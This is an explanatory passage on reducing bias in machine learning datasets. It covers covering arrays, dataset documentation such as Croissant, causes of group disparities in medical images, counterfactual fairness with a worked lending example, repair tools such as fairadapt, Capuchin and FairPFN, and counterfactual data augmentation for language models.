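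The saving grows quickly with the number of attributes. Forty yes-or-no attributes allow about a trillion profiles, but nine profiles are enough to include every combination of answers for any two attributes. In the first profile, every answer is "no". Each attribute is then "yes" in a different set of five of the other eight profiles, and there are 56 such sets, enough for all forty attributes. Any two sets overlap and neither contains the other, so with the first profile included, all four pairs of answers occur. An engineer can create a test to match any profile, but a lender may find that nobody matches a profile of forty attributes.

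NIST (2019) contrasts covering arrays with orthogonal arrays, in which each combination appears equally often. Orthogonal arrays are closer to balanced datasets, but they do not exist for every set of attributes, and a covering array never needs more rows than an orthogonal array. However, a covering array only guarantees that each pair of attribute values appears at least once, so an attribute can still be correlated with the outcome.

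The method also assumes that most failures involve only a few attributes, as *TestifAI* (2026) notes. That is often true of software, where one, two or at most three parameters trigger most faults, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, but it may not be true of discrimination. The guarantee also depends on how one divides the attributes, as *M³-Test* (2026) notes for tests of systems that answer questions about images. If the lender treats sex and ethnicity as one attribute with ten values, "every pair" includes every combination of sex, ethnicity and age, and the lender needs 40 groups instead of 20.

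*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) turns the idea into two measures for training data. The first is the share of all valid pairs (or triples) of attribute values that the data contains. The lender's attributes form 60 pairs, so files with 57 of them have 95% coverage. The second is the share of pairs in the population the model is used on that are missing from the training data. If this year's applicants include 50 of the pairs and two of those are missing from the old files, the figure is 4%. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model, but a model that is better overall may not be better for every group.

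### Recording where the data came from

Counting examples cannot show that a clerk was prejudiced or that people never agreed to the use of their data. Gebru, who co-wrote the 2018 face-analysis audit, developed *datasheets* with other colleagues to record this kind of information. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset explain how they collected and labelled it and what it is suitable for. *Croissant* (2024) lists datasheets among several formats meant to make a dataset's origin and biases visible. Sony published a datasheet for its image benchmark.

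Software cannot easily search or compare prose documents. The Croissant format puts a dataset's description into labelled fields that a program can read. It was developed by MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces standards and benchmarks for machine learning. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires only basic facts, such as the dataset's name, creator, licence and publication date, and leaves information on collection, labelling and consent optional.

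A dataset's makers can use the optional fields to record which person or program assigned each label. If a lender knows which clerk decided each application, it can compare the clerks and re-examine the files of one who refused unusually many women. The makers can also attach statistics, which could include the counts that Moskovitch and Jagadish recommend. Version 1.1 has standard consent tags, such as "General Research Use", which let a program check whether a proposed use is allowed.

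Other information is harder to check. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* adds fields for how the data was collected and for its known biases and limitations, but the entries are free text. In an example record from FAIR², the biases listed include too many shopping malls and too few hospitals. A program can check that such a field has been filled in, as NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* does for datasets submitted to the AI conference, but it cannot easily check that the entry is true or complete.

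MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now have Croissant descriptions. This figure measures adoption, and testing whether the descriptions reduce discrimination would require comparing models built with and without them. The COMPAS experiment is somewhat relevant, because Asudeh and colleagues used counts to identify a scarce group and improved predictions by adding records. But the improvement came from the extra records, so a description helps only if someone acts on it.

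### Three causes of a difference between groups

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) divides the causes of bias in medical images into three families. Let A be the protected attribute, T the patient's true condition (which nobody observes directly), X_T the signs of that condition in the image, and Y the recorded diagnosis.

- In a *prevalence disparity*, the condition is more common in one group: P(T | A) differs between groups.
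- In a *presentation disparity*, the same condition looks different: P(X_T | T, A) differs.
- In an *annotation disparity*, the same condition gets different labels: P(Y | T, A) differs. This is label bias.

Any of the three can be legitimate or not:

| Disparity | A difference the model should learn | A difference it should not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to dermatologists distorts how common a skin disease seems in each racial group |
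| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue differs in density | Doctors in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease |
| Annotation | Doctors consider age when deciding whether a patient has osteoporosis | Software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English |

As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would remain if the model were used in an unbiased setting. The data cannot show this, so the decision requires medical knowledge and ethical judgement.

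The three causes can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a hospital has ultrasound scans of 1,000 patients from each of two ethnic groups, and has recorded a disease in 200 patients from the first group and 100 from the second. Each of the following explanations fits the figure for the second group:

| What happened in the second group | Patients who are ill | Scans that show the disease | Recorded diagnoses |
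|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: many ill people could not get to the hospital | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Presentation: doctors referred patients early, when half the cases were not yet visible | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Annotation: software misread half of the positive reports | 200 | 200 | 100 |

In the first case, the hospital can recruit more ill patients from the second group or give more weight to those it has. In the second case, 100 ill patients are recorded as healthy because doctors relied on the scans. Re-reading those scans would not help, so the hospital needs new ones, taken at the same stage of the disease in both groups. In the third case, a radiologist can correct the records by re-reading the existing scans. Joint balancing would apply the same weights in all three cases, because the counts are the same.

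Re-reading the scans would expose the annotation problem, but the hospital would have to follow up the patients to distinguish the other two explanations. A fourth possibility is that the disease really is rarer in the second group and the records need no repair.

### When label bias does the most harm

The harm from label bias depends partly on how easily a model can tell which group a person belongs to. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain this by splitting a prediction into parts:

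P(Y | X) = Σ_a P(Y | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X)

If the image X clearly reveals the group, the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including one that reproduces the wrong labels. Otherwise, the model has to use nearly the same rule for everyone, and correct labels from one group can compensate for wrong ones from the other.

Jones and Glocker tested this on eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and an attribute such as age or sex. They changed 25% of the positive labels in one group to negative, trained models on the altered labels and tested them on the original ones. To measure how recognisable the groups were, they trained a classifier to identify them and calculated its AUC, which was 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs and at least 0.98 for sex in chest X-rays. Where the AUC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The higher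 the AUC, the more accuracy the mislabelled group tended to lose. This fits the earlier finding that label bias is most harmful when combined with strong proxies, and suggests that a dataset description should include how well the other features predict each protected attribute.

### The limits of removing group information

If recognisable groups make label bias worse, an obvious response is to hide the group from the model. *Fair representation learning* does this by training a model to discard information about the protected attribute while keeping whatever else is useful. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that this has a basic limit. They call the method effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have used, and harmless if what remains predicts the test labels as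 well as the full image does. Let X_A be the features that reveal the group. The argument assumes well-trained models and unlimited data:

1. An ordinary model uses X_A only if it helps to predict Y in the training data once X_T is known. The method can therefore be effective only if X_A is informative in the training data.
2. Discarding X_A costs nothing only if it does not help to predict Y in the test data once X_T is known. The method can therefore be harmless only if X_A is uninformative in the test data.
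3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, X_A cannot be informative in one and uninformative in the other, so the method cannot be both effective and harmless.

Researchers often split one dataset at random to create test data, and in such tests the method can at best match ordinary training. But a loss of accuracy is not always a bad sign, because the test labels may be biased too.

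Removing group information might still help if the bias is absent when the model is used. To test this, Jones and colleagues trained models 660 times on five sets of medical images, adding each of the three disparities in turn and testing on unaltered data. Removing the information improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only with presentation disparities, and only when the images clearly revealed the group. When they did not, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. This was partly surprising because the 2023 paper had suggested the method for prevalence disparities and expressed doubt that any existing method could deal with unfair presentation disparities. The added biases were artificial and may be simpler than real ones.

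### Choosing a remedy

Taken together, these results suggest the following remedies:

| Problem | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|
| Some combinations have too few records | Collect records that fill several gaps at once |
| Prevalence differs only because of who got into the data | Recruit the missing people, or reweight the records |
| Presentation differs because of how the data was collected | Collect new data in the same way for every group; removing group information may help if the group is easy to recognise |
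| Labels follow different standards | Relabel every group by the same standard |
| The difference is real and will persist when the model is used | Train as usual, perhaps with the protected attribute as an input |

The law may restrict the last remedy, and may sometimes restrict even storing the protected attribute. A lender with no record of its applicants' ethnicity cannot count the applicants in each ethnic group or find gaps between the groups. A description also cannot include a factor that nobody has noticed, such as whatever was interfering with the blond-hair task.

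Categories can also be disputed. The COMPAS label has four racial categories, and "other" contains 3,249 records. That category would pass almost any threshold even if one of the populations within it were missing. An example in the MLCommons specification lists two genders and links each to a definition in the public database Wikidata. The links clarify the terms, but people may still disagree about who belongs in each category and whether sex or race can be treated as a cause in a graph at all.

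Finally, a description cannot prove that its causal graph is correct. Data can rule out some graphs, such as one that implies two correlated variables are uncorrelated, but Jones and colleagues point out that opposing causal models can fit the same dataset. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that people choose between such models partly on political grounds. Someone who blames a group's lower recorded creditworthiness on past discrimination will draw a graph in which the data is biased, while someone who blames it on individual behaviour will draw one in which it is not.

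## Repairing records with a causal model

A lender that has settled on a causal model, however provisionally, can use it to repair its records. For each file, it works out what the features and the outcome would have been if the applicant's sex or ethnicity had been different, and it trains on the result. The usual aim is *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for any person with features x and protected attribute a,

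P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′. The condition after the bar is the person's actual record, from which one infers the background factors U. The left side is the prediction she gets. The right side is the prediction she would get if the attribute had been a′ and her background factors had stayed the same. Since both sides start from the same record, the definition compares a person with herself and not with other people who happen to look similar.

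The simplest way to meet this requirement is to predict only from variables that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. Changing the attribute in the model alters only the variables it affects, so predictions based on the others stay the same.

### The lender's calculation

Suppose income X, in thousands, follows the equation

X = 40 − 8A + U

where A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. U has the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The lender approves anyone with an income of at least 35, which means 84% of the advantaged group and 27% of the disadvantaged one.

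An applicant with A = 1 has an income of 34, so the lender refuses her. Her background factor is U = 34 − 40 + 8 = 2. With A set to 0, her income would have been 40 + 2 = 42 and the lender would have approved her, so the rule is not counterfactually fair.

The lender repairs its files by setting A to 0 in all of them. This adds 8 to every income in the disadvantaged group and leaves the other incomes unchanged, so everyone's repaired income is 40 + U. If the lender also recomputes the decisions with the same cutoff, a model trained on the repaired files learns to approve applicants with repaired incomes of at least 35, who make up 84% of each group.

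The lender has to repair new applications too. If it enters the woman's actual income of 34, the new model refuses her just as the old rule did. To make this repair, the lender must know each applicant's protected attribute when it decides. Similarly, the supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* proves that, in linear models where the attribute affects a feature but not the outcome, a regression on the feature alone is unfair. Adding the attribute to the regression makes it fair, because the weight on the attribute cancels the attribute's effect on the feature.

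The lender could also have set A to 1 in every file. Each repaired income would then be 32 + U, and the lender would approve 27% of each group at the same cutoff. Both versions are counterfactually fair, so counterfactual fairness doesn't determine how many loans the lender should make.

### A test on law school grades

Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from an entrance exam and earlier college grades. They assumed that race and sex affect all of these, which left no unaffected feature to use. For one model, Fair K, they assumed that a student's knowledge, which is unobserved, influences all the scores and is unrelated to race and sex. The model estimates this knowledge and predicts from it. Another model, Fair Add, first predicts each score from race and sex, then uses only the residuals, which are the differences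 between the actual and predicted scores. The residuals play the same role as U in the loan example.

| Model | What it uses | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Both scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Both scores | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of both scores | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. When Kusner and colleagues changed the students' race, the full model's predictions shifted, and the unaware model's shifted somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference because it had little effect on the scores. They generated the changed students from the Fair K equations, so the experiment shows how the method behaves if those equations are right, but it cannot test whether they are.

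The equations also add the effects of race and sex. If Black women faced a disadvantage greater than the sum of the two, the Fair Add model would include the extra disadvantage in their residuals, as if it were a characteristic of the individual students.

### Matching ranks with fairadapt

A lender rarely knows a number such as the −8 in the income equation. The free R package fairadapt estimates such effects from the data. The user supplies a causal graph and a two-valued protected attribute, and chooses one group as the baseline. The program goes through the variables that the attribute affects, in causal order, and replaces each value with the one at the same rank in the baseline group's distribution.

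Suppose a university wants to repair applicants' records, with women as the baseline. Sex affects school grades E, an admissions test and a final score. For a man with grades e, the program finds the repaired grades e* that satisfy

P(E ≥ e | man) = P(E ≥ e* | woman)

If a man's grades are better than those of 70% of the men, the program gives him grades better than those of 70% of the women. For the test, it finds his rank among men with the same original grades and gives him the result with that rank among women who have his repaired grades. It treats the final score in the same way, using the repaired grades and test result. On 500 synthetic applicants, this reduced the difference between the average scores of men and women from 0.70 to 0.08.

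In the loan example, the woman's income of 34 is higher than about 66% of incomes in her group. The income with that rank in the other group is 42, so matching ranks gives the same answer as the equation.

Ranks are less clear for counts and categories. If half the people in a group have no criminal convictions, they are tied, and the program has to assign their ranks partly at random. A person's repaired record, and possibly the decision about her, then depends partly on chance. Averaging many random repairs would make the decision more stable but would no longer guarantee fairness. Small groups are also a problem. If the data include only four disabled women over 60, there are too few to estimate which value corresponds to a given rank in that group.

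### Leaving accepted causes alone

These repairs remove every effect of the protected attribute, including effects that the lender may be entitled to consider. *Path-specific* versions of counterfactual fairness remove only some of these effects. The user marks the variables through which the attribute is allowed to influence the decision, and these keep their actual values while the rest of the record changes. In the Berkeley admissions case, for example, one could keep each woman's choice of department and remove only the direct effect of her sex.

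Suppose the disadvantaged group's incomes are 8,000 lower, with 3,000 due to shorter working hours and 5,000 to lower pay for the same hours. If the lender accepts working hours as a legitimate cause, the repair adds only 5,000 to the woman's income of 34,000, and she still gets the loan at 39,000. If the lender accepts the whole difference as legitimate, her income stays at 34,000 and she is still refused. Users of fairadapt can exempt a variable in this way. In the university example, exempting the test result left a difference of 0.30 between the average scores, compared with 0.08 without the exemption.

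Deciding which causes to accept can therefore matter as much as the equations. Some women may work shorter hours because they prefer to and others because they cannot find childcare, but the loan files do not record the reason.

### Capuchin and the repair of whole datasets

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Interventional Fairness*, also ask the user to sort attributes into admissible and inadmissible ones, but they do not need a full causal graph and do not rewrite anyone's record. Their system, Capuchin, treats discrimination as a violation of a rule that the database should obey. Among people with the same admissible attributes M, the outcome must be independent of the protected attribute and all other inadmissible attributes, written I:

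Y ⊥ I | M

Capuchin inserts and deletes records until the rule holds, and tries to make as few changes as possible. Suppose that, among applicants with similar jobs and incomes, the lender approved 30 of 40 men and 12 of 20 women. The smallest repair is to delete four of the eight refused women. That leaves 12 approvals among 16 women, or 75%, the same rate as for men.

Finding the smallest repair is computationally hard in general, so Capuchin uses a logic solver or one of several approximations. The simplest approximation is joint balancing within each combination of admissible attributes. Capuchin is thus closely related to ordinary dataset balancing. The main difference is that someone chooses on causal grounds which attributes to hold fixed. Both methods have the weakness that each added attribute divides the records into smaller groups.

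Salimi and colleagues use a college admissions example to show why it matters which variables are held fixed. One department admits 16 of 20 men and 16 of 80 women, while the other admits 16 of 80 men and 16 of 20 women. The college as a whole admits 32% of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity even though both departments discriminate.

One test of Capuchin used Adult, a set of about 48,000 American census records often used to predict who has a high income. Sex was the protected attribute. Hours, occupation, age and education were treated as admissible, and marital status as inadmissible, partly because Adult gives household income for married people and more of the men in it are married. The measure of discrimination compared the odds of a favourable prediction for men and women with the same admissible attributes. The most flexible version of Capuchin removed almost half of the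 discrimination and reduced accuracy by only 1%.

On about 7,000 COMPAS records, every version of the repair reduced the direct effect of race on predictions of reoffending. But Salimi and colleagues treated earlier convictions as admissible, so if police arrested Black people more readily, that bias remained in the data.

Capuchin's guarantee applies to groups, not individuals. If an unrecorded factor leads a college to favour men in half of its decisions and women in the other half, the effects cancel out and the college still satisfies the fairness rule. Salimi and colleagues accept this because, unlike individual counterfactuals, the rule can be checked against data.

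### FairPFN and synthetic causal models

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, try to do without a user's causal model altogether. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on about 1.5 million artificial causal models. Each training round had four steps:

1. A program generated a random causal model in which a protected attribute with two values affected some of the other variables.
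2. It produced a dataset from this model, including biased outcomes.
3. It cut every arrow leaving the protected attribute and recomputed the outcomes for the same people.
4. The transformer received the biased data and had to predict the recomputed outcomes.

After three days of training on one graphics card, FairPFN can take a real table, with the protected attribute marked, and return predictions without further training. It approximates an average over possible causal models φ:

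p(y_fair | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y_fair | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

Here D is the user's dataset. A causal model gets more weight if it fits D well and if similar models were common in training. When two models fit equally well, the one with the higher p(φ) gets more weight. FairPFN therefore still relies on causal assumptions, which its designers made when they chose what training data to generate.

Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on the law school data and on Adult. The protected attribute's average effect on the predicted probability was below 0.01 on both datasets, and accuracy was close to that of an unrestricted model. For individuals, changing the attribute moved the prediction by less than 0.05 on the law school data and less than 0.2 on Adult. They calculated these effects from assumed causal graphs, so the results depend on those graphs even though FairPFN did not use them.

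The current version of FairPFN handles only one binary protected attribute, and it assumes that nothing in the data causes that attribute or shares a hidden cause with it. When this assumption is false, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier and leaves the bias in place. It also doesn't correct for attributes the user has not marked. On the law school data, it reduced the influence of race, but its predictions became more strongly correlated with sex. It is therefore not yet well suited to intersectional groups, although Robertson and colleagues believe the method can be extended to several attributes.

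Independent evidence is scarce. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) examines TabPFN, the general-purpose model whose design FairPFN follows. It notes that TabPFN's fairness lacks detailed testing when the data contain misleading correlations or the population changes, both of which a lender should expect.

### Which outcome a repaired record should carry

A repaired record needs an outcome as well as features, and the lender can either copy the old outcome or recompute it. For the woman whose income changes from 34 to 42, the copied outcome is a refusal and the recomputed outcome is an approval.

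The effect on a model can be large. Suppose the lender repairs all incomes and trains a model that approves an applicant if most people with the same repaired income have an approval on file. Below 35, the old rule refused everyone, and from 43 upwards it approved everyone. Between those values, it approved the advantaged group and refused the disadvantaged one. With copied outcomes, the model therefore follows whichever group is larger:

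| Decisions | Advantaged group approved (%) | Disadvantaged group approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 84 | 27 |
| Copied outcomes, disadvantaged group 40% of files | 84 | 84 |
| Copied outcomes, disadvantaged group 60% of files | 27 | 27 |
| Recomputed outcomes | 84 | 84 |

All three new models treat the groups alike, but the one in the third row extends the old discrimination to everyone. Copying the old outcome makes sense if it was correct and would have been the same whatever the person's sex or ethnicity, but makes little sense if it was a decision that the lender suspects was prejudiced.

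Kusner and colleagues keep the recorded outcome as the target and restrict what the model can use to predict it, which has the same effect as copying. fairadapt and FairPFN use recomputed outcomes. Recomputing an outcome requires an equation for it. If the lender estimates that equation from its clerks' decisions, everyone is treated as the clerks treated the baseline group. This removes the difference between the groups but preserves any mistakes the clerks made about both groups.

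Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, has since argued against training models to imitate past decisions. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), he points out that a lender does not know which of its refusals were mistakes. He adds that a lender that believes its old decisions were biased should probably not train a model to reproduce an adjusted version of them. It could instead predict a real-world outcome, such as default.

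Even a correctly recorded default can reflect discrimination, though. If employers turn away qualified people from one group, those people are more likely to lose their income and default. A counterfactually fair model leaves out this extra risk, but the borrower still has to repay the loan from her actual income of 34. Silva suggests using predictions based on actual circumstances to screen out extreme cases, then ranking the remaining applicants by their counterfactually fair scores. Public funds or tax incentives for banks could cover part of the additional losses. This combination seems reasonable, since a repaired dataset does not protect a borrower who cannot afford the repayments.

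### What the data cannot settle

The income equation uses the same U whether A is 0 or 1, so it assumes that someone who earns 2,000 more than her group's average would also have earned 2,000 more than average if she had been in the other group. But different traits might help people in each group. For example, an outgoing manner might raise men's pay and lower women's.

Silva describes this with a correlation ρ between the incomes that the same person would have with A = 0 and with A = 1. Nobody can observe both incomes, so neither the loan files nor any experiment can reveal ρ. If the two incomes are jointly normal, the answer for the woman who earns 34 varies as follows:

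| ρ | Her expected income with A = 0 | Chance that it is at least 35 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 92 |
| 0 | 40 | 84 |
| −0.4 | 39.2 | 82 |
| −1 | 38 | 100 |

The original equation corresponds to the first row.

One response is to calculate bounds instead of a single answer. In this case the chance of approval is at least 82% whatever ρ is, so the lender can be fairly confident that the woman would have got the loan. For an applicant from the same group who earns 26, the bounds are useless, because if ρ is 1, her counterfactual income is 34 and the lender would certainly have refused her, while if ρ is −1, it is 46 and the lender would certainly have approved her. Silva recommends more work on bounds, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) credits Wu and colleagues with deriving some for counterfactual fairness.

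The arrows in the causal model can also be wrong. Suppose A stands for ethnicity, and people from the disadvantaged group more often live in a region with low wages for everyone. The average income difference between the groups is still 8,000, but ethnicity itself causes 5,000 of it and the region accounts for the other 3,000. A lender that leaves the region out of its model would raise an income of 28,000 to 36,000 and approve the loan, although the correct counterfactual income is 33,000.

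Hidden causes can also link the background factors of two features, such as income and savings. According to Rosenblatt and Witter, Kilbertus and colleagues studied how sensitive counterfactual fairness is to such links, which can undermine the guarantee that the repaired information is independent of the protected attribute. A model that looks fair under the assumed graph may then actually be unfair. fairadapt lets the user declare suspected hidden causes. It can adjust for some of them and may stop with an error if the counterfactual cannot be calculated, but it can do neither for a cause that nobody suspects.

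### Methods that need less of the graph

If several causal models are plausible, the lender can require approximate fairness under all of them. *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) summarises a method by Russell and colleagues that allows a person's prediction to change by at most a small amount δ when the protected attribute changes. The lender could train a model to stay within this limit under each of its candidate equations. This protects against choosing the wrong candidate, provided the right one is on the list.

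Other methods require less causal detail. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template, the Standard Fairness Model, in which the user only sorts the variables into the protected attribute, the features it affects, the features that may share a cause with it, and the outcome. The user doesn't have to draw the arrows within each set. fairadapt can also work from just the causal order of the variables. In the university example, this reduced the difference in average scores to 0.03, although the order implied the same graph as before.

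According to Tian and colleagues, Ma and colleagues go further and learn from the data without a predefined graph. Tian and colleagues add a hidden variable that helps determine the protected attribute, and a setting that trades accuracy for fairness. They report better counterfactual fairness than earlier methods on both synthetic and real data. But none of these methods can learn ρ from the data, so any method that produces a single counterfactual for each person has to make an assumption about ρ.

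### The dispute over demographic parity

Causal assumptions that are so hard to check are worth making only if they provide something that a simpler measure does not. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that the assumptions add very little, because counterfactual fairness is practically the same as demographic parity, and offer a proof in each direction.

The first proof starts from a counterfactually fair model and assumes that the background factors are independent of the protected attribute:

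1. Each person in group a has the same distribution of predictions with her actual attribute as with a′.
2. Averaged over the group, the predictions therefore have the same distribution as if everyone in it had the attribute a′.
3. Because the background factors have the same distribution in both groups, this is also the distribution of predictions in group a′.
4. The two groups therefore have equal approval rates, which is demographic parity.

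Silva agrees that this holds in the simplest case, but not in general. If the lender treats working hours as an accepted cause and one group works longer hours, a model can satisfy path-specific fairness and still approve that group more often. Demographic parity may also fail if the protected attribute and the features share a cause.

In the second proof, Rosenblatt and Witter derive counterfactual fairness from demographic parity. They take any model with equal approval rates across groups, declare its prediction to be the background factor U, and define a new model that returns U. Changing the protected attribute does not change U, so the new model is counterfactually fair. Silva objects that labelling a prediction U does not make it a cause of someone's income.

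His counterexample is easy to adapt to the lender. Suppose it scores applicants by how far their income lies above or below their own group's average:

score = (income − group average) / 5

The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. The woman with an income of 34 scores (34 − 32)/5 = 0.4. If ρ is 1, her counterfactual income is 42 and her score is still (42 − 40)/5 = 0.4. If ρ is 0, her counterfactual income could be anything in the other group's range, and her score would usually be different. The model is therefore counterfactually fair to her when ρ is 1 but usually not when ρ is 0, even though the data are the same.

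Silva is therefore right that the two definitions differ, and Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a model with demographic parity can violate counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model. Their second theorem applies when they can choose the causal model, but a lender has to defend its own as an accurate description of what determines people's incomes.

Rosenblatt and Witter have a stronger case on practical grounds. On law school data and two other datasets, they compared the three methods from the 2017 paper with simple programs that give every group the same distribution of predictions while preserving the order of people within each group. Two of the simple programs did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. Part of the comparison is flawed, because they implemented one of the three methods by deleting only race and sex, although the original method excludes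 every feature that race and sex affect. But under the usual assumption that ρ is 1, matching ranks within groups satisfies both definitions in a simple case like the lender's, and the simple programs are much easier to run.

The causal approach is more useful when the lender wants to keep some differences between groups and remove others. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that removing the overall difference between groups during training is almost never enough to control the separate causal effects behind it. In experiments, Robertson and colleagues similarly found that a method trained to equalise group outcomes did about as badly as random guessing when they compared each person's prediction with her counterfactual one.

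## Training on text and speech with the protected attribute changed

In *counterfactual data augmentation*, developers add copies of training examples with the protected attribute changed, so that a model trains on the same text about a woman and about a man. A few words in a text often reveal a person's group, and a program can change them. Repairing a loan file instead requires an equation for every variable that sex or ethnicity affects, and nobody has such equations for a job reference or an online comment.

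### From a sentence to its copy

Suppose an employer trains a model on old job references, each labelled with whether the applicant did well in the job. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the words that mark the group, usually from a list with entries such as "she", "mother" and "Ms".
2. Swap each of them for its counterpart.
3. Repair the grammar and, in some versions, change names to match.
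4. Give the copy the same label as the original.
5. Train the model on originals and copies together.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that carries out the first three steps but does not change names. It turns "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" into "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it". Because "her" can become either "him" or "his", the program selects one based on the neighbouring words. It skips quotations and phrases such as "Black Friday" and "White House".

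Other sentences become false when the attribute is changed. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a passage about Queen Victoria, who had to live with her mother because she was young and unmarried. In the changed copy, King Victor has to live with his mother. The copy is grammatical, but there was no King Victor, and the convention that made Victoria live with her mother would probably not have applied to him. Qian and colleagues accept such falsehoods in general training text, but advise against the method for tasks such as detecting misinformation.

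The share of swaps that should leave the answer unchanged depends on the task. Demir and colleagues collected 2,582 pairs of chatbot requests that differ only in race or gender, and had a language model sort them under rules developed with experts. In 67% of the pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, both versions should get the same answer. In 15%, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, the answers should differ. In the other 18%, either approach is acceptable.

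### Adding copies or replacing originals

The method dates from about 2018. According to *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026), Zhao and colleagues first used it to reduce gender bias in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Others later trained on the altered copies alone, or replaced words at random instead of adding copies.

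An invented set of 200 online comments shows the difference. Half are about Muslims and half about Christians, and moderators have labelled some of them hateful:

| Training data | Comments about each group | Hateful, about Muslims (%) | Hateful, about Christians (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Originals and copies | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Copies only | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Random half replaced by copies | about 100 | about 40 | about 40 |

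Training only on the altered copies reverses the association, so it is mainly useful as further training for a model that has already learned from the originals. Random replacement keeps the dataset the same size, which matters when it contains billions of words.

Adding copies with the group swapped makes the label independent of the group, as joint balancing does, but it also balances the group against everything else in the text. Each remaining phrase appears equally often with "Muslims" and "Christians", including phrases nobody thought to label. This is an advantage over reweighting, as long as the swapped texts make sense.

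### Names and grammar

Names complicate the second step. "Jamal" suggests both a sex and an ethnicity without determining either, so a program has to choose which association to change. Qian and colleagues include names because earlier studies found that swapping them reduced bias.

Swapping gender in a sentence is harder in languages where other words must agree with the noun. In Spanish, changing "the tired nurse" from male to female means changing all three words, from *el enfermero cansado* to *la enfermera cansada*. Parihar and colleagues credit Zmigrod and colleagues with a method for making grammatical swaps in such languages.

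In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of swapping 85 Dutch terms that refer to social groups. In two of them, a large language model rewrote each post, either choosing the new group itself or taking it from the list of terms. The third method substituted terms from the same category, such as nationality, and the same part of speech, but it still changed "speak Dutch" to "speak Latina".

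The fourth method tried every term on the list and, to avoid unnatural swaps, kept a copy only if a language model assigned it at least as high a probability as the original. In a post telling Moroccans to go back to their country, "Turks" is a more plausible substitute than "Germans", because both Moroccans and Turks are minorities that face this kind of abuse in the Netherlands. In practice, the filter kept copies with ungrammatical adjectives and accepted a change from "coming out as female" to "coming out as young".

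### PANDA and learned rewriters

Qian and colleagues trained a neural network, the *perturber*, to do the rewriting. They first paid 524 people to rewrite passages so that a chosen person had a different gender, ethnicity or age. This produced PANDA, a dataset of 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages. After training on these pairs, the perturber could take a passage, a word referring to a person in it and a target such as "man", and change every word that refers to that person to match the target.

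One test sentence described a woman who bent over "to kiss her friends cheek". The perturber correctly changed this to "his friends cheek", while one rule-based tool produced "him friends cheek" and another changed nothing. The perturber's output was also closer to human rewrites on all three similarity measures.

Qian and colleagues then used the perturber to rewrite the training text of RoBERTa, a widely used language model, and trained a new model called FairBERTa on the result. They compared the two models on several bias tests. HolisticBias measures how often a model assigns significantly different probabilities to sentences about different groups, so a lower score is better. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one, so 50% is ideal.

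| Test and attribute | RoBERTa, 16 GB of text | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender (%) | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (%) | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race (%) | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race (%) | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| HolisticBias, age (%) | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
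| CrowS-Pairs, age (%) | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |

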